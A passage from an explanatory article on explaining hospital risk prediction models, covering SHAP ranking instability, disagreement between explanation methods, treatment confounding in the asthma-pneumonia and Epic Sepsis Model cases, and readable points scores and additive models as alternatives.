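These results are also for whole models, so they come from the easier test. Five strong factors could also change order considerably while all staying in the top five. *Explainable artificial intelligence for personalized prognosis in pancreatic cancer* notes that features of similar importance may swap ranks when a model is retrained, even with the same settings. A clinician can probably rely on a factor far ahead of the rest, but should read little into the order of two factors with similar bars.

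Some changes in the list after retraining are informative. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (2022), a survey, describes a kidney injury study that compared a model's explanations across hospitals. These explanations, together with the model's performance, could help estimate whether the model would transfer to a new site.

### Missing results and random draws

A list can also change because the record changes. If a patient has had no lactate test, the software may fill in the average value. In a weighted sum, lactate's attribution is then exactly zero, so it cannot appear on the list. If the software instead estimates the patient's lactate, as the Sepsis ImmunoScore does, lactate can have a sizable bar. When the laboratory reports the real value, that bar changes even though the patient's blood has not, and the other bars may change too if the model includes interactions.

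Sampling error can reorder the list even if the record stays the same. If two factors have exact attributions of 3.0 and 2.8 and the estimates are off by about half a point, the factors could switch order each time a nurse reopens the screen. The ImmunoScore avoids this with its fixed seed, but its reproducibility test covered only one trained model and one explanation method.

### When methods disagree

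Developers can choose among many explanation methods besides SHAP. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods, and 21 had seen methods conflict over the same prediction. Most worried about differences in which features came top, their order, and whether each raised or lowered the score. Almost all thought attribution sizes could not be compared between methods.

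Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two lists have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that are in the same position in both lists. If one method lists lactate, breathing rate and creatinine, and another lists lactate, creatinine and blood pressure, feature agreement is two-thirds and rank agreement is one-third. Sign agreement counts only the shared features that push the score in the same direction in both lists.

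The study compared six explanation methods on criminal-justice, credit, text and image data. For a neural network with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple people, so their lists tended to run in opposite orders. Agreement on rank fell as the lists got longer and tended to be worse for more complex models. On news articles, where every word is a feature, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. In 86% of responses to a follow-up exercise, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or did not know how to resolve the disagreement.

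Two conflicting lists can both be right if the methods behind them measure different things, as they often do. A plain gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in one input, while SHAP compares the patient with a reference group. LIME, another popular method, fits a simple weighted sum to the model's scores near the patient, so it explains her difference from similar people, as Aas and colleagues point out. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023) concludes that at least one of two conflicting lists must be wrong, but this only follows if the methods measure the same thing. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) cites the argument that a single true internal reason for a prediction generally does not exist. The display usually shows clinicians one list, and they have no way to know how different another would have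 been.

### How much lists agree on hospital data

Brankovic and colleagues measured this for individual patients, using data from Australian hospitals. One task was to predict whether an adult on a ward would trigger a "red flag" in the next eight hours, meaning a vital sign crossed a limit that requires an urgent response. The other was to predict whether a child would return to the hospital within 30 days. They used SHAP to explain boosted trees, and both SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition to explain a neural network.

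| | Ward deterioration | Children's readmission |
|---|---|---|
| All methods agree on the top factor | 84% | 55% |
| All agree on the top two, in any order | 20% | under 1% |
| All agree on the top three | under 3% | – |
| SHAP sign agreement, top factor | 99% | 97% |
| SHAP sign agreement, top five | 86% | 75% |
| SHAP sign agreement, all features | 58% | 41% |

The rapid drop after the first factor is the most important result. Another reasonable choice of model or method would replace several of the factors in a five-factor display. The comparison changes the model and the method at once, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from each.

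Even the 84% may be too high. SHAP on the boosted trees ranked length of stay or another administrative feature first for 37% of patients, while deep Taylor decomposition did so for only 2.7%. If those figures cover the same patients, the two methods could agree on the top factor for at most 66% of them.

Brankovic and colleagues also checked whether the top factor matched the vital sign that later triggered the red flag. It did for 48% of patients with SHAP on the boosted trees, and for 69% and 73% with SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition on the neural network. Leaving out patients whose top factor was administrative raised the figures to between 75% and 80%. This is encouraging for a nurse who wants to know what to watch, but it tests how well the list predicts the next alarm. A list can fail that test and still describe the model accurately, as when a long stay raises the score most and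 SHAP correctly puts it first.

The patient-level analysis included only correct predictions, so it provides no evidence about the lists that accompany false alarms. Clinicians would need those lists to overrule the model.

Other healthcare comparisons report similar results in less detail. In *Explainability in action*, Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) tested explanation methods on four public healthcare datasets. LIME and SHAP had the strongest rank agreement of the pairs they compared, but the agreement varied by dataset. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* reports that Stenwig and colleagues compared models of intensive-care mortality and found that the models' SHAP rankings often differed from each other and from medical knowledge.

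### Lists that change by the hour

Most hospital scores update during a stay, and the way developers summarize measurements over time can by itself change the list. *Explainable machine learning for real-time deterioration alert prediction to guide pre-emptive treatment* (Brankovic, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a Queensland model that predicts red flags two to eight hours ahead. It turns the past 24 hours of each main vital sign into about ten features, including the minimum, maximum, mean, latest value and slope. The display lists the ten largest contributors and refreshes with every new observation.

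Suppose a patient's systolic pressure was 88 at noon yesterday and has been near 120 ever since. "Minimum systolic pressure" may top her list until noon today and then disappear. The slope is even more sensitive, because it is the difference between the last two readings divided by the time between them. A fall from 120 to 116 gives a slope of −1 per hour if the readings are four hours apart, but −24 per hour if a nurse takes them ten minutes apart.

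Brankovic and colleagues suggest that such lists can indicate how a patient is deteriorating. They interpret one example, with a low breathing rate, oxygen problems and low blood pressure, as respiratory failure, perhaps from too much opioid medication. Another, with low blood pressure and low temperature, looks to them like sepsis. These interpretations rely on several factors, and the later comparison found little agreement beyond the first factor. But a doctor can reach the same diagnosis from two lists that name different breathing measurements. The clinician on the 2023 study advised against measuring rank agreement for this reason. A better test would be whether doctors shown different lists for the same patient reach the same conclusion.

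Some models take in the whole sequence and produce an attribution for every feature at every hour. *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness* (Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues, 2020) describes a Danish example, xAI-EWS. Its neural network predicts sepsis, acute kidney injury or acute lung injury from hourly averages of 33 vital signs and laboratory tests over 24 hours, or 792 inputs. Deep Taylor decomposition, a form of relevance propagation, then works backward through the network, dividing the output among the units in each layer until it reaches the inputs.

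Suppose one unit has a relevance of 10, and three units in the layer before it contributed 3, 1 and −2 to its value. The basic rule divides the relevance in proportion to these contributions, giving 15, 5 and −10. In most of the network, Lauritsen and colleagues use a rule that ignores negative contributions and gives 7.5, 2.5 and 0. They chose it because it produces simpler explanations, but it means the display can never show a factor that lowers the risk. At the inputs, another rule divides relevance in proportion to the squares of the network's weights, so this last split ignores whether the patient's values are high or low.

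The display shows the ten parameters with the highest average relevance, with larger dots at the hours that mattered more. For one patient with a sepsis score of 76%, the top parameters were a fast breathing rate, a fast pulse and low albumin. The breathing rate and pulse did not appear to be rising, but their dots grew toward the present because the network gave recent values more weight. Inspection by emergency doctors was the only check on the quality of the explanations.

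A display with one line per parameter has to combine the hourly values, and how it does so can change which parameter comes first. Suppose breathing rate has a relevance of 1 in each of 24 hours, while lactate has 18 in the latest hour and none before. Breathing rate ranks first by average, 1 to 0.75, but lactate ranks first by the latest hour. With methods that allow negative values, an early +6 and a later −6 add up to zero, so a parameter that strongly affected the score disappears from the list. Splitting a vital sign into hours can also change its total conditional Shapley value, as the duplicate pulse reading did, because values from neighboring hours are often nearly identical.

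Developers could measure this reshuffling by counting how many of the top five factors remain after each update and comparing that with the change in the score. *Explainable machine learning for predicting ICU mortality in myocardial infarction patients*, which used the eICU database, did a similar check on predictions, measuring how often a correct prediction for a patient became wrong at a later time window.

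### Averaging and grouping

Caraker and colleagues retrain a model with different random seeds and average the SHAP values, which makes the order of the features more stable. Suppose the average gap between two features' attributions is a third of the gap's standard deviation across training runs. By their formula, a single model puts the two in the wrong order 37% of the time, and an average over 25 models does so about 5% of the time. The figure of under 1% that they report for 25 or more models therefore can't apply to pairs this close. If two features are interchangeable, averaging over any number of models won't settle their order, and the list should show them as tied.

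A list averaged over a set of models explains the average of their scores, so a hospital that adopts this remedy should also average those models' predictions. The Queensland model already averages both the predictions and the SHAP values of 1,000 trees, each trained on a different sample of admissions. The 2023 comparison used other models, so it did not measure how steady the Queensland model's lists are.

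Other remedies change the explanation method or the model. *MCIR* (2026) presents a method for features that depend on each other and tests it on household energy data by adding 5 to 20 copies of one feature. The order of the original four features still changed by 0.47, on a scale where 0 means no change, 1 means no relationship and 2 means a complete reversal. A comparison method scored 1. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This could make conflicting lists rarer, but agreement between methods is not evidence that the prediction is right.

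The simplest remedy for a bedside display is to group related features, as Aas and colleagues propose. In the kidney example, a single "kidney function" line would show 2 for both Model A and Model B, with either kind of Shapley value. In the hospital results, however, agreement on the top factor was no better when Brankovic and colleagues counted different summaries of the same vital sign as a match (82%) than when they required exact names (84%). The looser rule should have given at least as much agreement, which is another reason to treat these figures as approximate. Grouping also can't fix a disagreement between different kinds of factors, such as oxygen saturation and length of stay.

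A grouped line also hides which test the score depends on. If the creatinine result came from another patient's blood, a nurse who sees "kidney function" has less to check than one who sees "creatinine 2, urea 0". A display could show the group first and let her open it to see each result, its time and its attribution.

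## When does a listed factor reflect the care given and not the illness?

A list of factors can be stable and exactly calculated and still mislead a clinician, because the model learned from patients whom doctors were already treating. If doctors give one group unusually intensive care, fewer of its members die, and the model learns that belonging to the group lowers the risk. This is treatment confounding, in which a feature predicts a better or worse outcome because of the care it triggers, not because of the illness. Doctors also order tests because they are worried about a patient. The model learns that the order raises the risk, and the display then lists the order as a contributing factor, although it reflects a concern the doctor already had.

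### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example comes from a 1990s Pittsburgh project to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients died. Clinical experts chose 46 inputs, including age, breathing rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma.

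In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues report that a program that learned if-then rules found a lower risk of death in pneumonia patients with a history of asthma, even though doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. They explain that hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have deprived patients with asthma of that care.

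The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew of ways to fix it, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also get aggressive treatment and so look like low-risk patients. The team therefore chose logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs to a probability. In that model, asthma also lowered the predicted risk, but the team could correct this by changing one weight.

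The papers from the 1990s document only part of this story. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule-learning program and lists asthma among its inputs. Its sample rules concern young patients with adequate oxygen and patients with very low blood pressure. Neither this paper nor the one by Cooper and colleagues reports an asthma rule or mentions intensive care for asthma patients, and none of the 46 inputs records whether a patient went to intensive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 talk abstract, Caruana recalls asking the project's doctors about the asthma rule, and they reasoned that hospitals "probably" admitted patients with asthma at once, possibly to intensive care. In slides from the same year, Caruana (2017) adds that people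 with asthma often seek care sooner.

The intensive-care explanation is therefore the doctors' informed judgment, not a measurement. Another possible explanation is that doctors admitted people with asthma whose pneumonia was mild enough that they would have sent anyone else home. Because the data cover only inpatients, these admissions would lower the asthma group's death rate even if intensive care made no difference. Inputs such as breathing rate would account for some of the gap, though.

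Caruana's account is also our source for the decision not to use the networks on patients. The project's researchers remained interested in the networks. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) found that a neural network predicted best in a second group of patients, and estimated how using it would affect the cost and quality of care.

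Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on the same 14,199 patients and found the same pattern. Their additive model has a graph for each feature, and for a few pairs of features, showing how much it adds to the score. The graphs for asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain all showed a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, like those with asthma, got earlier or more aggressive care. They say an expert can edit such a model by deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

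### A correct attribution and a bad decision

A better explanation method would not have helped. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of pneumonia patients have asthma and that, under usual care, 10% of patients without asthma die and 5% of patients with asthma die. A model with asthma as its only feature learns these two death rates exactly. Its average score, which is the baseline, is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 5% = 9.5%. A patient with asthma has a score of 5%, so the SHAP value for asthma is −4.5 percentage points. With only one feature, there is no credit to divide, so marginal and conditional Shapley values are the same and there is no sampling error.

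Now suppose that 15% of the patients with asthma would die if doctors sent them home. The model's score cannot reveal this, because it is an average over the treatments that patients actually got:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = \sum_t P(t \mid \text{asthma})\,P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}, t)$$

Here t is a treatment, such as intensive care or care at home. If hospitals admit every pneumonia patient with asthma, the weight on home care is zero, so the 15% does not appear in the data.

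The display shows "asthma: −4.5", which accurately describes the model but is a very bad reason to send a patient home. If a hospital discharged everyone with a score under 6%, deaths among 1,000 patients with asthma would rise from 50 to 150. If the hospital then retrained the model on its new records, with the care of other patients unchanged, the average score would be 10.5% and asthma would have a SHAP value of +4.5. The sign would flip because the care had changed, even though the disease and the formula had not.

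Cooper and colleagues knew their data had this weakness. They stated their assumption that a patient with a very low chance of dying in the hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. Patients with asthma break that assumption in the invented example, and they may well have broken it in the real data too, if the doctors' explanation is right.

Whether the asthma factor is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unedited pneumonia model is correct for a health insurer that wants to know how many patients will die under usual care. The model needs editing only if doctors will use it to choose treatment.

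### Orders, drugs and the time of a test

The asthma factor looked odd enough for someone to question it. Many hospital models also use staff actions as inputs, such as antibiotic orders, lactate tests and vasopressors (drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure). These usually move the score in the direction a clinician would expect, so they are less likely to be questioned. A mortality model will tend to give higher scores to patients on vasopressors, because doctors give these drugs to patients in shock. Stopping the drug would lower the score but could kill the patient.

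Caruana and colleagues describe a patient with a 93% predicted risk of readmission within 30 days. The six factors that raised the score most were all drugs, including chemotherapy, steroids and ondansetron, which treats nausea. Together they raised the predicted odds of readmission more than fourfold. Caruana and colleagues infer that the patient has cancer that may not be responding to treatment, and warn that the model is not causal. A discharge planner looking for modifiable factors should not conclude that withholding the nausea drug would keep the patient out of the hospital.

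Even the absence of a test is informative. In the pneumonia data, a zero for blood urea nitrogen could mean either a normal result or no recorded result, and the additive model treated zero as lowering the risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. A bar labeled "urea nitrogen: lowers risk" could therefore reflect either healthy kidneys or a doctor's impression that the patient looked healthy.

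Sicker patients also have more data in their records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anesthetic services. Compared with patients in the healthiest class of a standard scale of physical status, patients three classes sicker had about five times as many days with laboratory results and nearly seven times as many with medication orders.

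The hour of a test can matter as much as its result. Hospitals draw routine blood samples early in the morning to have results ready for rounds, so a sample taken at 3 p.m. or midnight more often suggests that someone was worried about the patient. Agniel and colleagues studied this in 2018, and a later review, *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, reports that the time of day of a test order sometimes predicts death better than the result does. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) reports that, on average, patients with abnormal white cell counts were more likely to be alive three years later than patients with normal counts from tests at unusual hours.

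### Predicting from the doctor's actions alone

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues then tested how well a model could predict outcomes from what staff did, without any measurements. They used billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. For a patient with a heart attack, the first day's charges might list two troponin tests (for heart damage), a blood culture, aspirin and heparin, but no test results or vital signs. They compared a neural network trained on such charges, plus demographic and provider details, with published models that used full health records.

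| Outcome | AUROC, first-day charges | AUROC, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call the charge models' performance close to that of the full-record models. This overstates the similarity for deaths, where the charge model ranked 11% of pairs wrongly and the full-record model 5%. But the comparison also put the charge model at a disadvantage. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m., it had only half an hour of charges to use, while the full-record models had 24 hours of data and came from only two hospitals.

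The result shows that staff actions are enough for a fairly good prediction. It does not prove that models with full records rely on them, because vital signs and orders carry some of the same information, as creatinine and urea do. If a model does rely on orders, its list of factors could confuse a clinician. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition and rules the condition out when the result is normal. The model may still report a high risk because the test was ordered.

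The same thing could happen to the woman with the hip repair, whose blood culture order added 3 points to her sepsis score. If the doctor who placed the order sees the list, that factor only reflects his own suspicion. A nurse who does not know about the order might mistake it for separate evidence. If the doctor then orders antibiotics to be safe, the patient's score may rise again, although her condition has not changed.

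### The Epic Sepsis Model before treatment

The most detailed evidence of this problem in a deployed score concerns the Epic Sepsis Model, which the EHR software maker Epic Systems supplies to many American hospitals. The model is a logistic regression that updates a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested it on 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took the first order or use of antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that someone already suspected sepsis. They then limited the test to earlier and earlier scores. The PPV and sensitivity below are for the hospital's alert threshold of 6.

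| Scores included | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only scores before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only scores before those criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, the model ranks patients no better than chance, and its PPV is about what the hospital would get by choosing patients at random. The type of order mattered too, with an AUROC of 0.61 for scores before any fluid order and 0.53 for scores before a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, a senior researcher on the study, suspects that some of the model's data encode clinicians' suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally" (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review).

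That interpretation is reasonable, but the design of the test may also explain part of the drop. Scores before treatment come from early in the stay, when the record holds fewer vital signs, results and other data. Kamran and colleagues also used each patient's highest score before the cutoff. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours, while half of those without sepsis stayed for more than 86 hours and so had far more chances to reach a high score. This could lower the AUROC even for a model that used no orders, and might help explain why the reported AUROC fell below 0.5.

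Epic told Becker's that other organizations had published positive results with the same model in different workflows. These results do not necessarily conflict with Michigan's, since an alert can still help if it speeds up treatment for a patient already suspected of having sepsis. EHRIntelligence reports that Epic has updated the model to version 2.0, so the Michigan figures should not be applied to that version without a new test.

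Timing matters more for the factor list than the exact AUROC. In 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, staff had ordered or started something, most often a lactate test, before the patient met the criteria. An alert at that point may be correct and its list accurate, but its readers already know much of what the list contains.

### Removing the staff's actions

The obvious remedy is to train the model without data on orders and treatments. Kamran and colleagues built such a model for comparison, using vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits.

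Leaving treatments out of a model often removes information needed to predict risk accurately. Suppose that 90% of patients with normal blood pressure get no vasopressor and have a 5% risk of death. The other 10% have normal pressure only because of the drug, and their risk is 30%. A model that includes the drug as an input can give each group the right score, but a model without it gives everyone 7.5%. The nurse of a patient in shock would then see normal blood pressure listed as a factor that lowers the risk.

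Removing the orders from the data still leaves some information about them, because a lactate result exists only if someone ordered the test. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) estimates results for tests that doctors did not order, but states that the prediction model can still partly recover the pattern of testing. It also measures how much that pattern contributes to the predictions, and other developers could usefully do the same.

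More seriously, this remedy would not have solved the asthma problem, because asthma is part of the patient's history and the treatment that probably caused the problem was never an input. Deleting asthma from the inputs would give patients with asthma the average score, 9.5% in the invented example, when their risk at home is 15%. Inputs such as wheezing and chronic lung disease could also let the model partly identify who has asthma. An expert could instead redraw the asthma graph, but would have to get the 15% from a source other than the data. The edited model would also appear less accurate in any test on past patients, because only 5% of those with asthma died.

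Caruana and colleagues mention two other repairs for the neural networks. One is to retrain them without any asthma patients, which removes from the training data the people for whom accurate predictions matter most. The other is to relabel every asthma patient in the training data as having died, which would treat needing care as if it were the same as dying.

An easier step would be to keep the orders in the model but list them separately. The display for the woman with the hip repair could show that measurements added 12 points and staff actions added 3, so the doctor could see how much of the score came from his own order. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues point out that the two can be hard to separate, because a lactate test that is merely routine in the morning round is probably a sign of worry at midnight.

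### Moving the prediction earlier

Another remedy is to train and test the model only on what was in the record before staff acted. The 1997 pneumonia data included the most abnormal finding from the first 48 hours in the hospital, which could come well after the decision to admit. The 2005 study instead used the first values available to doctors.

An earlier prediction uses less data, and the Michigan results suggest that for sepsis the data available by then may not predict much. A hospital that silenced its model after the first order would also lose some useful alerts. For example, a doctor may order a lactate test, get called away and not see the result for hours.

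Developers also have to choose which moment the model should predict. Many label their training data with the time a patient meets Sepsis-3, a standard definition of sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met that definition, so a model that gave four hours' warning would still alert three hours after these clinicians would have begun treatment. Reading a written case is easier than spotting sepsis on a busy ward, so the real gap may be smaller. But if developers instead train the model to predict when doctors start antibiotics, it will learn to imitate the doctors, including their delays and oversights.

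### Modeling the treatment

The most direct remedy is to predict what would happen under each treatment. For the patient with asthma, the model would predict a 5% risk in the hospital and 15% at home, and the display could show that sending her home adds 10 percentage points. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues planned similar models, which would predict outcomes separately for inpatients and outpatients using a new database that included both.

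Data on patients treated at home and in the hospital are not enough, because doctors choose whom to send home. Suppose they send home the 25 mildest cases out of every 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma, and one of the 25 dies. A model that simply compares the two groups estimates a 4% risk of death at home and 5% in the hospital, which again makes sending people home look safer. Correcting this requires data on equally ill patients who got different treatment, and a record of everything that influenced the choice. Some of those influences are seldom in the EHR, such as whether a relative can look after the patient or how ill the patient looked to the doctor. If doctors never send a certain kind of patient home, no method can estimate the risk of doing so from their records without an outside assumption.

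Randomly assigning patients to the hospital or home would solve the problem, but Cooper and colleagues considered this unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home. They proposed randomizing clinicians instead, giving only some of them the model's advice when deciding whom to admit. The advice would count as useful if patients did at least as well and more of them could stay at home. Such a trial tests the decisions clinicians make using the model's scores. If the advice led to more deaths among asthma patients by sending them home, the trial would reveal this, provided that it enrolled enough of these patients to detect the extra deaths.

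## Can a score that staff can read replace an explained complex model?

The Pittsburgh team could correct its logistic regression by changing one weight because the whole calculation was visible. Researchers call such a model inherently interpretable. It needs no separate explanation method because the factors that clinicians see make up the calculation itself. A hospital that wants staff to understand its scores can either explain a complex model, usually with SHAP, or use a readable model from the start. The choice depends mostly on how much less accurate the readable model is and whether reading it helps anyone find mistakes.

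### Adding up points

The simplest readable models are points scores. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) fits on one chart. A nurse gives each of six observations 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal, and adds 2 points if the patient is on extra oxygen. According to *Exploring the impact of age on the predictive power*, a total of 5 or more indicates medium risk, and 7 or more should prompt an emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills.

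A computer can also produce the points. In *AutoScore*, Xie, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) generated a nine-item table for predicting death in the hospital among intensive-care patients. Here are both scores for the woman with the hip repair, with invented values for the measurements missing from the earlier example.

| Measurement | NEWS2 points | AutoScore points |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate 24 | 2 | 12 |
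| Oxygen saturation 96%, no extra oxygen | 0 | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure 98 | 2 | 8 |
| Heart rate 112 | 2 | 13 |
| Temperature 37.9°C | 0 | 5 |
| Alert | 0 | – |
| Age 71 | – | 14 |
| Platelets 220 | – | 0 |
| Blood urea nitrogen 30 | – | 9 |
| Lactate 2.9 | – | 8 |
| Total | 6 | 69 |

The patient's NEWS2 total is 6, and one more breath per minute would make it 7. If the nurse recounts and gets 18 breaths per minute instead of 24, the total falls to 4, below both thresholds. The nurse can work this out from the chart without software. NEWS2 also doesn't name a disease, so its warning would be right for this patient even though she is bleeding and does not have sepsis.

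Her AutoScore total is 69 out of a possible 162. Of the test patients who scored 64 or more, about 38% died. Those patients were in intensive care and were scored on their average first-day values, so for a ward patient the table only shows how the score is calculated.

She gets more AutoScore points for age than for anything else, but her age is not unusual. AutoScore counts points up from the lowest-risk age group, people under 30, and gives everyone from 48 to 77 the same 14 points. The average patient in the data also gets about 14 points for age, so a SHAP list with that patient as the baseline would show almost no contribution from her age. Because a points score also has a baseline, a clinician who takes the largest number as the main reason for concern may misread it.

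### How a computer chooses the points

AutoScore first ranks the candidate inputs, 24 in this case, by their importance in a random forest. It splits each measurement into up to five ranges and fits a logistic regression to get a weight for each range. Then it divides all the weights by the smallest one and rounds the results to whole numbers. Xie and colleagues stopped at nine inputs because adding more barely improved the predictions. Clinicians can move the cutoffs between ranges to familiar values.

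Rounding can do a lot of damage. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, give the example of a model with weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Half of the inputs disappear, and the first no longer counts for more than the next two. Multiplying the weights by 3 before rounding gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which keeps much more of the pattern. FasterRisk tries many such multipliers. It starts from good models with only a few inputs and unrounded weights, then rounds the weights one at a time, choosing the direction that hurts the predictions least. A table converts the total to a risk using this formula:

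$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s + w_0)/m}}$$

Here s is the patient's total points, w₀ is a constant and m is the multiplier.

FasterRisk returns a collection of almost equally accurate scorecards for clinicians to choose from. Two of its cards for breast lesions had AUROCs of 0.853 and 0.859 on test data, but a 50-year-old woman gets a point for her age on only one of them. As with the two kidney models, the problem is that several sets of factors predict about equally well. Making the model readable does not solve this, but the people choosing a card can see the alternatives.

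### Curves and pairs

Points scores have sudden jumps. In AutoScore, a heart rate of 111 earns 8 points and a heart rate of 112 earns 13. The additive models that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia replace the ranges with a graph for each feature and add graphs for some pairs of features. They called the method GA2M. Its modern version is the explainable boosting machine, which Microsoft Research developed and which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes as comparable in accuracy to the best black-box models. The GA2M formula is:

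$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The left side is the log-odds of the predicted risk p. β₀ is the baseline, each f_j is the graph for one feature, and each f_ij is the graph for a pair of features. The software first builds the single-feature graphs by boosting many small decision trees. It then looks for pairs that explain some of the remaining error and keeps the most useful. The pneumonia model has 46 single-feature graphs and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

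To score a patient, the software reads one value off each graph and adds them up. The average risk of death in the pneumonia data was about 10%, or −2.2 in log-odds. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. For an 86-year-old whose fever adds exactly 1 and whose other values add zero, the total is −0.85, which is a risk of 30%. Caruana and colleagues shift every graph so that it averages zero over the training patients. For a model with no pairs, the values on the graphs are therefore exactly the marginal SHAP values in log-odds, and no separate explanation method is needed to calculate them.

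The earlier two-sign sepsis model shows why the pairs are needed. It predicted a risk of 5% with neither sign, 15% with high lactate alone, 10% with a fast heart rate alone and 40% with both. A model that matched the first three figures by adding one log-odds value for each sign would predict only 27% for a patient with both. Adding a pair term of 0.58 in log-odds raises that prediction to 40%.

### Rudin's argument

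Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain unreadable ones. Rudin treats an explanation as a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the first model, so the explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that is wrong for a tenth of cases gives people no good reason to trust either model.

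Rudin also argues that readable models don't have to be less accurate. When the data are a table of meaningful features, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In a project to predict power failures in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results let the team correct the data and its own assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly.

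Part of the argument for simple scores is that they have fewer inputs for staff to enter wrongly. Rudin discusses a criminal-justice score with more than 130 inputs. If staff enter each of 130 inputs wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 73% of people will have at least one wrong input. For the seven inputs of NEWS2, the figure is 7%. Staff can also see what a simple score leaves out. A nurse who knows that a patient's hemoglobin has fallen can see from the chart that NEWS2 does not include hemoglobin, so she should take it into account herself. If hemoglobin is missing from a list of a complex model's top five factors, she cannot tell whether the model lacked the result or gave it little weight.

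Rudin suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require organizations to report how accurate a readable model would be. This would be fairly easy to follow, and hospitals could then see any accuracy they gained by using the more complex model.

Rudin's objection that explanations must be wrong is stronger against methods such as LIME, which fit a simpler model that might disagree with the original model for some patients. The objection does not apply very well to SHAP, which does not fit a simpler model. When the software calculates SHAP values exactly, they are correct under their definition.

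But an exact SHAP list doesn't let a clinician redo the calculation. In the two-sign example, the patient with a 40% risk had a SHAP value of 20 percentage points for lactate. If the lactate result was a laboratory error and the true value was normal, the predicted risk would drop by 30 percentage points, because the risk that the two signs added together would also disappear. With NEWS2, correcting a reading changes the total by exactly the difference in points, so a nurse who suspects a wrong value can immediately check whether the alert depends on it.

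Models built to be readable can still grow too large to read. The readmission model that Caruana and colleagues built has 4,456 terms. For each of three patients, they printed only the six terms that raised the risk most. That is a list of contributing factors, and it leaves things out just as a short SHAP list does. They estimate that often fewer than 100 terms are relevant to any one patient, but a discharge planner won't read 100 graphs either. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle only about seven items at once.

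### Accuracy on the same patients

Several studies have trained both kinds of model on the same hospital data. The table gives AUROCs.

| Prediction | Readable model | Complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | GA2M, 0.857 | LogitBoost, 0.849 |
| Readmission within 30 days | GA2M, 0.783 | LogitBoost, 0.784 |
| Death in the hospital after intensive care admission | AutoScore, 0.780 | Random forest, 0.809 |

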